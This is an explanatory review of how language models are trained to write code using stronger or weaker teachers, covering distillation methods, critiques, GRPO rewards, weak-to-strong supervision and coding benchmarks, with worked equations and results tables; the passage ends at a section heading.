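# Strong teachers and weak supervisors in AI code generation: distillation, critiques and weak-to-strong training

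## What does it mean for one model to supervise another's code?

A language model writes a program as it writes any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how probable each next token is. The training signal can come from people, from running the program, or from a second language model. Using a second model is now routine. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Hugging Face's review of published training recipes, describes the method as widely used among the year's leading models.

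The model that supplies the training signal is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The teacher may be better or worse at programming than the student, and experiments on these two cases answer different questions.

### One bug, four signals

Take a small task: given a list of intervals, merge those that overlap, and count intervals that share an endpoint as overlapping. The intervals [1, 3] and [3, 5] should become [1, 5]. A student writes this:

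```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The program sorts the intervals and extends the last merged interval whenever the next one begins before the merged one ends. It correctly merges [1, 4] and [2, 6] into [1, 6], but it leaves [1, 3] and [3, 5] unmerged because line 4 has `<` where it needs `<=`.

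A teacher can ignore this attempt and write its own program, with `<=` in the right place, for the student to reproduce. Such a program is a reference solution, and training on it is supervised fine-tuning. Each training step raises the probability that the student gives to each next token in the reference solution. Training minimises the sum of −log(probability) over all the tokens, so a token that the student already expected hardly changes the weights. If the student gave `<=` a probability of 0.3, that token adds about 1.2 to the loss, while a predictable `return merged` adds almost nothing. When the teacher wrote the text, the method is called off-policy distillation. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, its drawback is that the student practises in situations the teacher tends to reach and gets little practice in the ones its own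 mistakes lead to.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a complete attempt, or rollout, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) defines a token's score as the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. Suppose the student gave `<` a probability of 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The score is ln 0.1 − ln 0.7, or about −1.9, so training makes that token less likely. On `sorted`, where the two models agree, the score is near zero. The score can therefore single out the faulty character, which a verdict on the whole program could not do. But the teacher scores each token without taking into account how the attempt ends, a limitation that *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) points out for agents that work over many turns.

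A critique is written feedback. Here it might read, "Intervals that meet at an endpoint stay separate; try [1, 3] and [3, 5]." A more detailed critique could also say that line 4 needs `<=`, which gives the student the fix. The student can use either critique immediately, without changing its weights, by revising its program with the critique in its prompt. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures a similar skill called self-repair, in which a model receives the problem, a wrong program and the error message or failing test, and must produce a corrected program. That feedback comes from running the code rather than from a second model.

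Critiques can also be used in training. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses methods in which the student model, when given extra information such as feedback, provides token-by-token training targets for the same model without that information. The judge that wrote the feedback therefore doesn't need to expose any probabilities or use the same tokenizer as the student.

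The simplest signal is a label of correct or incorrect. In reinforcement learning, the label serves as a reward, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematics problems. The student makes a group of attempts at each problem, and GRPO adjusts each attempt's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

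If two of eight attempts at the interval task pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, each passing program gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Every token in a failing program gets the same −0.6, including both the harmless `sorted` and the faulty `<`. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, their rewards don't differ, so the student learns nothing from that problem. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* lists this weakness alongside the computation needed to make so many attempts.

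A label can also be a training target. A student can learn to judge programs by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on program-label pairs, and most early work on weak teachers used labels this way.

### Passing ability down and drawing it out

In strong-to-weak supervision, the more familiar arrangement, the teacher is more capable at the task than the model it supervises. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes the student in distillation as typically smaller than the teacher. Experiments of this kind test whether the teacher's ability can be passed down, so that a cheaper model can do part of what an expensive one can.

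In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable model supervises a more capable one. The weak teacher has no superior skill to pass on, so the question is whether a supervisor can draw out an ability it lacks from a model that has it, which is usually called elicitation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up the standard experiment as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to serve as a ceiling for comparison. The tasks were language benchmarks, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and none involved writing programs.

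Suppose that in the interval task the teacher makes the touching-endpoints mistake and the student, left to itself, does not. The teacher's reference solution contains the bug, and the teacher may well label the buggy program "correct". Its token scores also penalize the right character. If the student gives `<=` a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the score is about −1.4. A student that learns perfectly from this supervision gets worse at the task. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a strong model might imitate its supervisor, errors included. They hope that pretraining has already given the strong model a good grasp of the task, and that the weak labels mostly indicate which task is wanted.

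A weak model is somewhat better placed to critique code than to write it, because checking a result often takes less skill than producing it. It might notice that a function returned the intervals [1, 3] and [3, 5] unmerged even if it could not write the function itself. How often this holds for real programs is an empirical question.

"Teacher" names a role and does not mean "stronger" or "larger". According to Hugging Face, the teachers for the model DeepSeek-V4 were specialists built from the same base model, each trained further in a single domain. For GLM-5, the teacher was an earlier version of the same model, which still had skills that later training had eroded. For Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-tool maker Cursor, the teacher was the model itself with a hint in its prompt. That teacher shares every weight with its student and is ahead only because it has more information.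 Such cases still count as strong-to-weak supervision, because the stronger model is the one that does better on the task as each receives it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a higher score does not guarantee a useful teacher, which must also offer capabilities beyond what the student has already met in training.

### Tests as the answer key

Code suits these experiments because a program can be run. A unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. A set of these tests can act as a verifier, which is a check that doesn't depend on either model's assessment. Comparing a program's text with a known solution works badly. The buggy interval program differs from a correct one by a single character, while a correct program built around a different loop may look nothing like the reference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models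 Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) judged programs by tests and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with a reference.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" established the usual score, pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of a model's k attempts passes. The paper estimates it by generating n attempts per problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1, the formula for each problem reduces to c/n. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Codex could therefore solve many problems that it did not solve reliably, so a weak supervisor that could only recognise a correct program could have improved the results considerably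 by choosing among its attempts.

Four collections of problems come up repeatedly in this field:

- HumanEval+ contains the 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, with far more tests: Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average from 9.6 per problem to 764.
- LiveCodeBench contains dated problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so that a tester can keep to those published after a model's training data ends.
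- CodeContests, released with *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), contains competition problems with example tests, hidden tests and machine-generated tests, plus correct and incorrect human submissions.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, which software engineers reviewed for clarity and fair tests.

The last of these is a selection from SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,294 issues drawn from 12 projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the whole codebase, and writes a patch. The score, called the resolve rate, is the share of issues for which the patch applies cleanly and passes all the required tests. Some of these tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, while others check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work.

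The best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench set. By September 2026 the top score on the Verified selection was 97.0%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models for its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. Scores on that leaderboard go as low as 7.8%, so the benchmark can still separate the smaller models that often serve as students, though it is no longer much use for comparing the best ones.

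Tests can miss bugs. A suite that never tests intervals with touching endpoints would pass the buggy interval program. Liu and colleagues describe a ChatGPT function that was meant to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, yet it passed every original HumanEval test. A manual check of the raw CodeContests data found that, for 62% of the problems a model appeared to have solved, a wrong program had passed the tests. Extra tests and stricter filtering cut this to 4%. Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

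### Who may see the tests

Supervision is also harder to study when tests are available, because the supervisor's own judgement matters less. If a researcher runs a teacher's reference solutions against tests and discards those that fail, even a poor teacher yields a clean training set, and the quality of that set is partly due to the tests. If GRPO takes its rewards from tests, no teacher is needed. A critic that has seen which hidden test failed can pass that information on in its critique, in which case the student's improvement is weak evidence of how well the critic understands code.

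In one case from OpenAI's audit, the tests for an issue in the Python tool pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so they reject many valid fixes. A critic with access to the tests could recommend that name and raise the resolve rate without understanding the bug.

An experiment has to state who sees the tests and when, because practice varies. Human entrants in programming contests get a few example tests and then a verdict on each submission, often with no reason for a failure. LiveCodeBench's self-repair task can give the model the test it failed. In SWE-bench the model sees none of the tests, but the repository's later history contains the human fix. The research group Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, therefore deletes that history and cuts off network access before each run. Neither step helps if the model memorized the fix during training,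 and OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some original fixes or problem details from memory.

Researchers can also rely on correct labels, which nobody would have in a real case of weak supervision. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked their student models against such labels many times while refining their methods. They also report holding out their largest model and about half of the language tasks to guard against tuning their methods to those labels.

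Which kinds of supervision a weak model could supply depends largely on how much each kind requires of the supervisor without tests.

| Kind of supervision | What the supervisor must know | What it costs | Do the student's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | How to write a complete working program | One full program from the teacher per problem, reusable for other students | Yes, through supervised fine-tuning |
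| Token-by-token scores | Which tokens are likely in a good program, including after a mistake by the student | One pass of the teacher over each attempt, plus access to its probabilities and usually a shared token vocabulary | Yes, through on-policy distillation |
| Written critique | Where the program goes wrong; a fix is optional | One piece of text per attempt, plus the student's revision | No, if the student only revises; yes, if it also trains on the feedback or the revision |
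| Correct/incorrect label | Whether the finished program works | Little per label, but GRPO typically uses eight or more attempts per problem | Yes, when the label is a reward or training target; no, when it only selects among attempts |

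## What does a student learn by copying a stronger model's solutions?

Off-policy distillation is simple. The teacher generates its solutions once, researchers choose which to keep, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Because the student needs only the teacher's text, the method also works with commercial models whose output probabilities aren't available.

### From a set of problems to a trained student

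Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, documented the process for contest programming. They gathered problems from four public collections and removed exact duplicates, leaving 28,904. They also searched for near matches with the benchmarks they planned to use, and checked 90 suspicious cases by hand without finding any real overlap. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote many solutions to each problem. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before giving its answer. The student learns to reproduce both the trace and the program. After the team discarded responses with missing parts or code that would not parse, 736,712 Python examples remained, about 25 per problem.

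Many pipelines also run the solutions against tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which uses the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, keeps only the traces that lead to correct code when a problem has tests. For problems without tests, it generally selects for longer traces, on the assumption that they reflect more thorough analysis. It also removes duplicate prompts by comparing sample inputs and outputs as well as wording, which cut the number of prompts by about 24%.

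Written out for one problem x and a teacher's response of N tokens, y₁ to y_N, the loss that fine-tuning then minimises is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the teacher's next token. The student writes nothing during this training. At every position its input is the problem plus everything the *teacher* wrote up to that point.

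*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly each token in the teacher's solution affects the student's training. The gradient on the token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token, so a token at 0.99 gets a gradient of 0.01 and one at 0.05 gets 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on where the student and teacher differ most, whether the teacher used a better algorithm or just phrased something differently.

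### What the teachers' text has contained

A student can also learn offline by matching the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token, if the teacher exposes it. In 2016, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush gave the name "sequence-level knowledge distillation" to training only on the text the teacher generates. WizardCoder (2023) and Magicoder (2024) applied this to code, training on programming exercises and answers that stronger models had written. Magicoder's method, OSS-Instruct, used fragments of open-source code as seeds for new exercises.

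Student models began training on reasoning traces in January 2025, when DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. The version with 32 billion weights (32B) scored 57.2% on LiveCodeBench.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how, by 2026, many leading laboratories had moved the final stage of training to on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers. Copying still has a place in these recipes. MAI-Thinking-1, for instance, is fine-tuned on its specialists' traces to combine what they learned.

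### How close the student gets

Three studies report scores for the same student before and after training, and for its teacher. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used maths and contest problems. The other two trained agents to work in whole repositories, where each training example is a trajectory, the full record of the teacher's reasoning, its commands and their output.

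Repository tasks with working tests are scarce, so Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created their own in *SWE-smith*. They used language models and scripts to break functions in 128 Python projects, kept the changes that made at least one test fail, and had a model write a bug report for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers kept at most three successful attempts per task because repeated solutions to easy tasks made students worse. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, did not use tests and generated far more trajectories.

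| Study | Student | Teacher | Examples | Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000, of which 5,000 on code | LiveCodeBench | 48.9% | 57.9% | 59.1% | 88% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 40.2% | 58.2% | 65% |
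| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 49.5% | 60.8% | 69% |

These are large gains for a few thousand examples, but they depend heavily on the student. When Shen and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-32B on the SWE-smith data, it reached only 25.3%, barely above its untrained score. They suspect that the SWE-smith method had been unintentionally tuned to the older model family. Part of the 33-point jump in the table may also come from learning to format tool calls. An agent that cannot do this fails however well it programs, and a student starting at 6.8% may have had a lot to learn about formatting.

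Researchers disagree about how much data a student needs. Li, Cao and colleagues got almost the same LiveCodeBench score, 57.5%, from 7,000 examples as from 17,000. Ahmad and colleagues found that scores were still rising at 736,712 examples. Their 32B student scored 61.8% on recent LiveCodeBench problems, against 65.6% for its teacher, R1. It matched R1 on easy problems but scored 31.5% on hard ones, against R1's 37.4%. On the same problems, they also tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which was trained on a public set of 17,000 R1 traces. It scored 30.1% overall and 2.4% on the hard problems. Li, Cao and colleagues had reported 57.0% from the same dataset, but they used a different selection of problems and averaged the scores differently, so the two teams' results are not comparable. Still, a small dataset looks much less sufficient on the newer problems.

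### Do the copied solutions have to work?

In the cleanest test of filtering, correctness accounts for the whole benefit. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, had a 4B model attempt 1,500 introductory contest problems eight times each, then retrained it on 1,300 of its own programs. When all of those programs passed every test, pass@1 on new problems rose from 20.4% to 25.5%. Training on programs that passed at least half of their tests, but not all, raised it by about two points. Training on programs chosen only for valid syntax, all of which failed some test, didn't raise it. Discarding correct programs did no harm as long as enough remained. Hiding three quarters of them made no measurable difference, while letting in a quarter of wrong ones lowered pass@1 by about 1.6 points.

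But those programs were the model's own, and its failures showed it nothing that it did not already do. A stronger teacher's failures can contain a good deal that is new to the student. Ahmad and colleagues trained a 14B student on three selections of R1's solutions:

| Solutions kept | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Those that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
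| An equal number that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The student did better on LiveCodeBench with wrong solutions than with right ones. According to the team, R1 failed mostly on the harder problems, so the wrong solutions exposed the student to harder material. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of correctness, but it does show a drawback of filtering out wrong solutions, which is that hard problems drop out of the training set.

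In mathematics, Li, Cao and colleagues trained a student on 4,618 traces with correct answers and, separately, on as many with wrong answers. The student averaged 66.3% over four benchmarks with the correct traces and 63.1% with the wrong ones, compared with 56.7% before this training. The traces with wrong answers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain that the correct ones did.

Shen and colleagues report something similar for agents. Their teacher changes a random part of a codebase and writes a description of the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. They measure overlap as the share of lines in the first patch that reappear in the second. Students trained on trajectories with full overlap did no better than students trained on trajectories with none. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody tested the patches, so one with no overlap might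 still work, and because the team estimates that three training runs per condition cannot reliably detect a one-point difference. By contrast, unfiltered teacher trajectories lowered the student's scores in SWE-OPD, another experiment with repository agents.

Recent recipes are designed to keep both the tests and the hard problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training a 30B student on 1.2 million traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with extra attempts at difficult problems. *FailForge* (2026) starts from tasks that the teacher fails every time, which standard filtering discards. It turns the failures into written advice for the teacher to use in a new round of attempts. It then deletes the advice from the successful trajectories before the student trains on them.

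A response can pass the tests and still be poor training text, because the test program extracts and runs only the code, while the student also trains on the text around it. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) gives the example of a 6,945-token response that solves a simple list exercise correctly and then continues with unrelated code about Android permissions. Another response to the same exercise took 114 tokens.

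### Mistakes the teacher didn't make

During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens, so it gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. This may cause only one bug in a ten-line function, but an agent's errors accumulate because each command determines what it sees next. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes how one early deviation can lead to an unfamiliar observation and then further errors, even if the training data contains many successful demonstrations.

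The SWE-smith student behaves much as this account predicts. In more than a quarter of its runs, it repeated the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, usually to display successive parts of a file. Its teacher did so in fewer than 4% of runs. Runs with a repetition of length ten failed 89% of the time, and 53% of the student's failed runs ended at a limit on steps or cost. When the student submitted a patch without being cut off, the patch was correct 60% of the time, close to the teacher's 63%.

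That is suggestive, but the loops may be more a symptom than a cause. Yang and colleagues found that simple interventions could reduce the repetition without improving the resolve rate. A student that hasn't located the bug may still fail when prevented from rereading the file.

Filtering makes the shortage of recoveries from errors worse. According to *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, keeping only successful traces can remove the failed installations, version conflicts and dead ends that could teach an agent to diagnose problems. Some datasets therefore include recoveries on purpose, and the gold-medal recipe includes traces in which the teacher improves an earlier solution. But the errors in these traces are still the teacher's. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning on prerecorded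 corrections fails because they don't match the situations the student gets into. This is a reason to have the teacher respond to the student's own drafts.

### Style or ability?

The best-known objection to copying comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks, including the HumanEval programming problems, the students did no better than before the fine-tuning and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters missed their errors. Training on ChatGPT's answers to just one kind of factual question worked much better, bringing a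 student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind.

A confident tone doesn't help a program pass its tests, so it can't explain the gains on LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. But style is among the things that change most when a student copies a reasoning model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the tokens whose ranking shifted most were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model's word frequencies were close to R1's, and suggests that R1's style of reasoning may itself be why distillation works.

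Li, Cao and colleagues tested that idea by damaging traces in controlled ways. All the scores are averages over the same four maths benchmarks:

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7% |
| Intact and correct | 66.3% |
| Every sentence with a word like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
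| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5% |

With two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used the telltale words 45 times as often as before training but still scored below its untrained self. The words therefore help little without the habits they usually accompany, such as checking a result, dropping a bad approach and going back. The student can evidently learn those habits even from solutions with many wrong numbers. Shen and colleagues found the same dependence on reasoning in repository work. When they removed the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student's resolve rate fell from 41% to 23%, about what Qwen3-32B scores with no further training. The 23% comes from a single run, but the gap is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

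Much of the student's gain seems to come from eliciting abilities it already had. Seven thousand examples are very few to learn programming from, and Li, Cao and colleagues got nearly the full benefit while updating less than 5% of the student's weights. Li, Qiu and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths solutions while ignoring every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. Its average score on five benchmarks rose to 38.2%, compared with 22.7% with the ordinary loss and 20.2% with no training. If the student were mainly acquiring new knowledge, ignoring the tokens it least expected should have lowered its scores. The ordinary loss did better, however, on puzzles of a kind absent from the model's pretraining. In their coding experiments, as in maths, a loss that gives unlikely tokens less weight worked better.

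On this reading, the 2023 result is compatible with the later ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps far more than extra imitation data, and the 2025 students started from much better base models. They also copied worked reasoning in the domain they were tested on, which the general ChatGPT conversations used in 2023 did not provide.

### When the teacher is too far ahead

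A very small student may be unable to use what a very strong teacher writes. Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. They compared long reasoning traces with short ones, and the solutions of a 72B teacher with those of a 3B teacher. For the Qwen2.5 students the average scores over five maths benchmarks were:

| Student size | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
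|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The paper puts the cutoff at 3B, but a student of that size already does as well with the larger teacher as with the smaller one. Long traces carry a bigger penalty, which persists in larger students. The 3B student scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

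In code the effect is milder, at least for the sizes that researchers have tried. Shen and colleagues trained an 8B student on trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, which resolves 50.5% of SWE-bench Verified, and again on trajectories from GLM-4.6, which resolves 60.8%. The student scored 31.7% both times. A 32B student scored higher with the stronger teacher, 49.5% against 46.6%, but only when the dataset was large. The stronger teacher harmed neither student, and the 7B student in OpenCodeReasoning reached 51.3% on LiveCodeBench by copying the far larger R1. All of these students are larger than the ones that long traces harmed in mathematics.

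A teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its text will teach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4.5-Air do about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, but Shen and colleagues found GLM-4.5-Air to be a much better teacher. They attribute this partly to its longer and more detailed reasoning. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compared students of three reasoning models, and the student of AM-Thinking-v1 beat those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on every benchmark, including LiveCodeBench.

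## What changes when the teacher scores the student's own attempts?

The SWE-smith student often got stuck displaying one part of a file after another, and training it to copy successful runs could do little to correct this. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own attempts, so the training data includes the student's loops, wrong steps and broken edits.

### From attempt to update

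For a coding agent, a round of training begins when the student receives an issue and a repository. It views files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a patch or runs out of steps. The teacher then scores every token the student wrote, in a single pass over the record of the attempt. The teacher uses file contents and test logs as context but doesn't score them, because the student didn't write them. The scores determine how the student's weights are updated, and the updated student makes the next batch of attempts.

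At any one point in the record, let p(v) be the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. The update aims to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) × [log p(v) − log q(v)]

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly, and large when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives very little. It is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas the forward version uses the teacher's.

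The full sum needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. A cheaper form uses only the token y that the student actually wrote. Its score, called the advantage, is the one from the interval example:

A = log q(y) − log p(y)

Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The advantage is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, or +1.10, so training makes the token more likely. If the student gave its token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.91, so training makes the token less likely, with more than three times the weight of the first example.

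An update based on one token is noisy but correct on average. The gradient of the divergence is Σᵥ ∇p(v) × [log p(v) − log q(v)]. The remaining term, Σᵥ ∇p(v), is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇p(v) equals p(v) × ∇log p(v), the gradient is the average of ∇log p(v) × [log p(v) − log q(v)] over tokens drawn from the student, and the recorded token is one such draw.

This objective has almost the opposite emphasis from copying. When a student copies a teacher's text, the tokens it least expects affect its weights most. For reverse KL, *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the average gradient on a token's raw score as p(v) × [log p(v) − log q(v) − D], where p(v) and q(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v and D is the reverse KL divergence. Suppose only two continuations are possible, and the student gives a probability of 0.001 to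 the one the teacher gives 0.9. Copying that token produces a gradient of size 0.999, while the reverse-KL gradient has a size of 0.001 × (6.80 + 2.29), or about 0.009. On-policy distillation is therefore good at correcting what the student already does, but slow to introduce something it almost never does.

Developers also have to decide how many of the teacher's probabilities to use. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) puts Qwen3's vocabulary at 151,646 tokens. If a student writes 100,000 tokens in one attempt, scoring the full vocabulary takes about 15 billion probabilities from the teacher, while the sampled-token form takes 100,000. The top-K loss is a compromise that uses only the K tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each point. With K at 128, it takes 12.8 million probabilities.

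### What scoring did for a repository agent

SWE-OPD, from November 2026, tests the method in a deliberately simple form on repository work. The student was Qwen3.5-9B and the teacher was Qwen3.6-27B. The student made one attempt at each of 5,000 tasks. The researchers kept every valid attempt, including failures and those that hit a length limit, and did not use pass or fail results in training. They also fine-tuned a copy of the student on about 5,000 of the teacher's attempts at the same tasks, including failures.

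The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro (which has longer tasks) and SWE-bench Multilingual (which covers several programming languages). The scores are resolve rates averaged over four test runs.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond its release version | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unfiltered teacher attempts | 54.8% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
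| On-policy distillation, top-K loss | 60.5% | 39.4% | 45.8% |
| On-policy distillation, sampled-token loss | 61.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% |

Both versions of on-policy distillation raised the student's scores on all three benchmarks, while copying lowered them. Both versions also beat the 59.2% that the paper lists for reinforcement learning on Verified. Neither loss is clearly better. The result tables omit the teacher's own scores, so we can't calculate how much of the gap the student closed.

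The comparison with copying is not decisive, for two reasons. First, the experiment lacks the usual baseline, in which the student copies only the attempts that resolved the issue. He, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline would be stronger and would probably recover part of the difference. Second, the two methods differ both in who wrote the text and in whether the student learns from the teacher's tokens or its probabilities. Training a student on the teacher's probabilities over the teacher's own attempts would have separated these two effects.

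The student's starting point matters too. The fine-tuned agents that gained 25 points or more from copying began at 6.8% and 24.4% on Verified, while Qwen3.5-9B began at 57.9%, after extensive training by its developer. The team's explanation is roughly that copying thousands of another model's attempts may disturb what such a student already does well. Training on corrections to the student's own attempts changes its behavior less.

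The researchers ran a second set of experiments, on about 4,000 internal tasks, to test whether the student has to keep making new attempts as it learns. In the offline version, the student made all its attempts before training, and the teacher scored them once. The researchers stored the teacher's 1,024 highest probabilities at each position, and the student trained on those. They also tried a much larger student, the 106B GLM-4.5-Air.

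| Student | Teacher | Version and loss | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | Untrained | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Online, top-K | 61.6% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Online, sampled-token | 61.3% | 38.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Offline, top-K | 60.2% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Offline, sampled-token | 63.7% | 36.5% | 46.0% |
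| GLM-4.5-Air | None | Untrained | 59.9% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-5.2 | Online, sampled-token | 60.4% | 37.1% | 45.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-5.2 | Offline, sampled-token | 60.4% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Offline, sampled-token | 62.5% | 39.7% | 46.2% |

The offline version used 416 GPU-hours instead of 1,024 for the Qwen student, and 768 instead of 2,808 for GLM-4.5-Air with its GLM-5.2 teacher. Because its stages can run one after another on the same machines, it also needed 32 GPUs at a time, compared with 64 for the online version. The teacher's scoring used the least compute of any stage. For Qwen, it took 48 of the 416 GPU-hours, compared with 176 for generating the student's attempts and 192 for training the student.

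The method is meant to train on what the student does now, so it is a little surprising that stale attempts work so well. They probably work because the student goes through the tasks only once, at a low learning rate, so its original attempts stay close to what it would write at the end. A longer run or a higher learning rate could widen the difference.

The DeepSeek teacher in the last row splits text into tokens differently from its student, which would normally rule out comparing their probabilities token by token. The researchers re-encoded each attempt with the teacher's tokenizer. Where a teacher token covered exactly the same characters as a student token, they compared the two directly. Elsewhere, they merged neighbouring tokens and averaged their log-probabilities. Even with this crude matching, the student gained more from DeepSeek than from GLM-5.2, which shares the student's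 tokenizer. The two teachers differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that a different tokenizer helps, but a shared one is evidently not necessary.

### A falling loss and a failing agent

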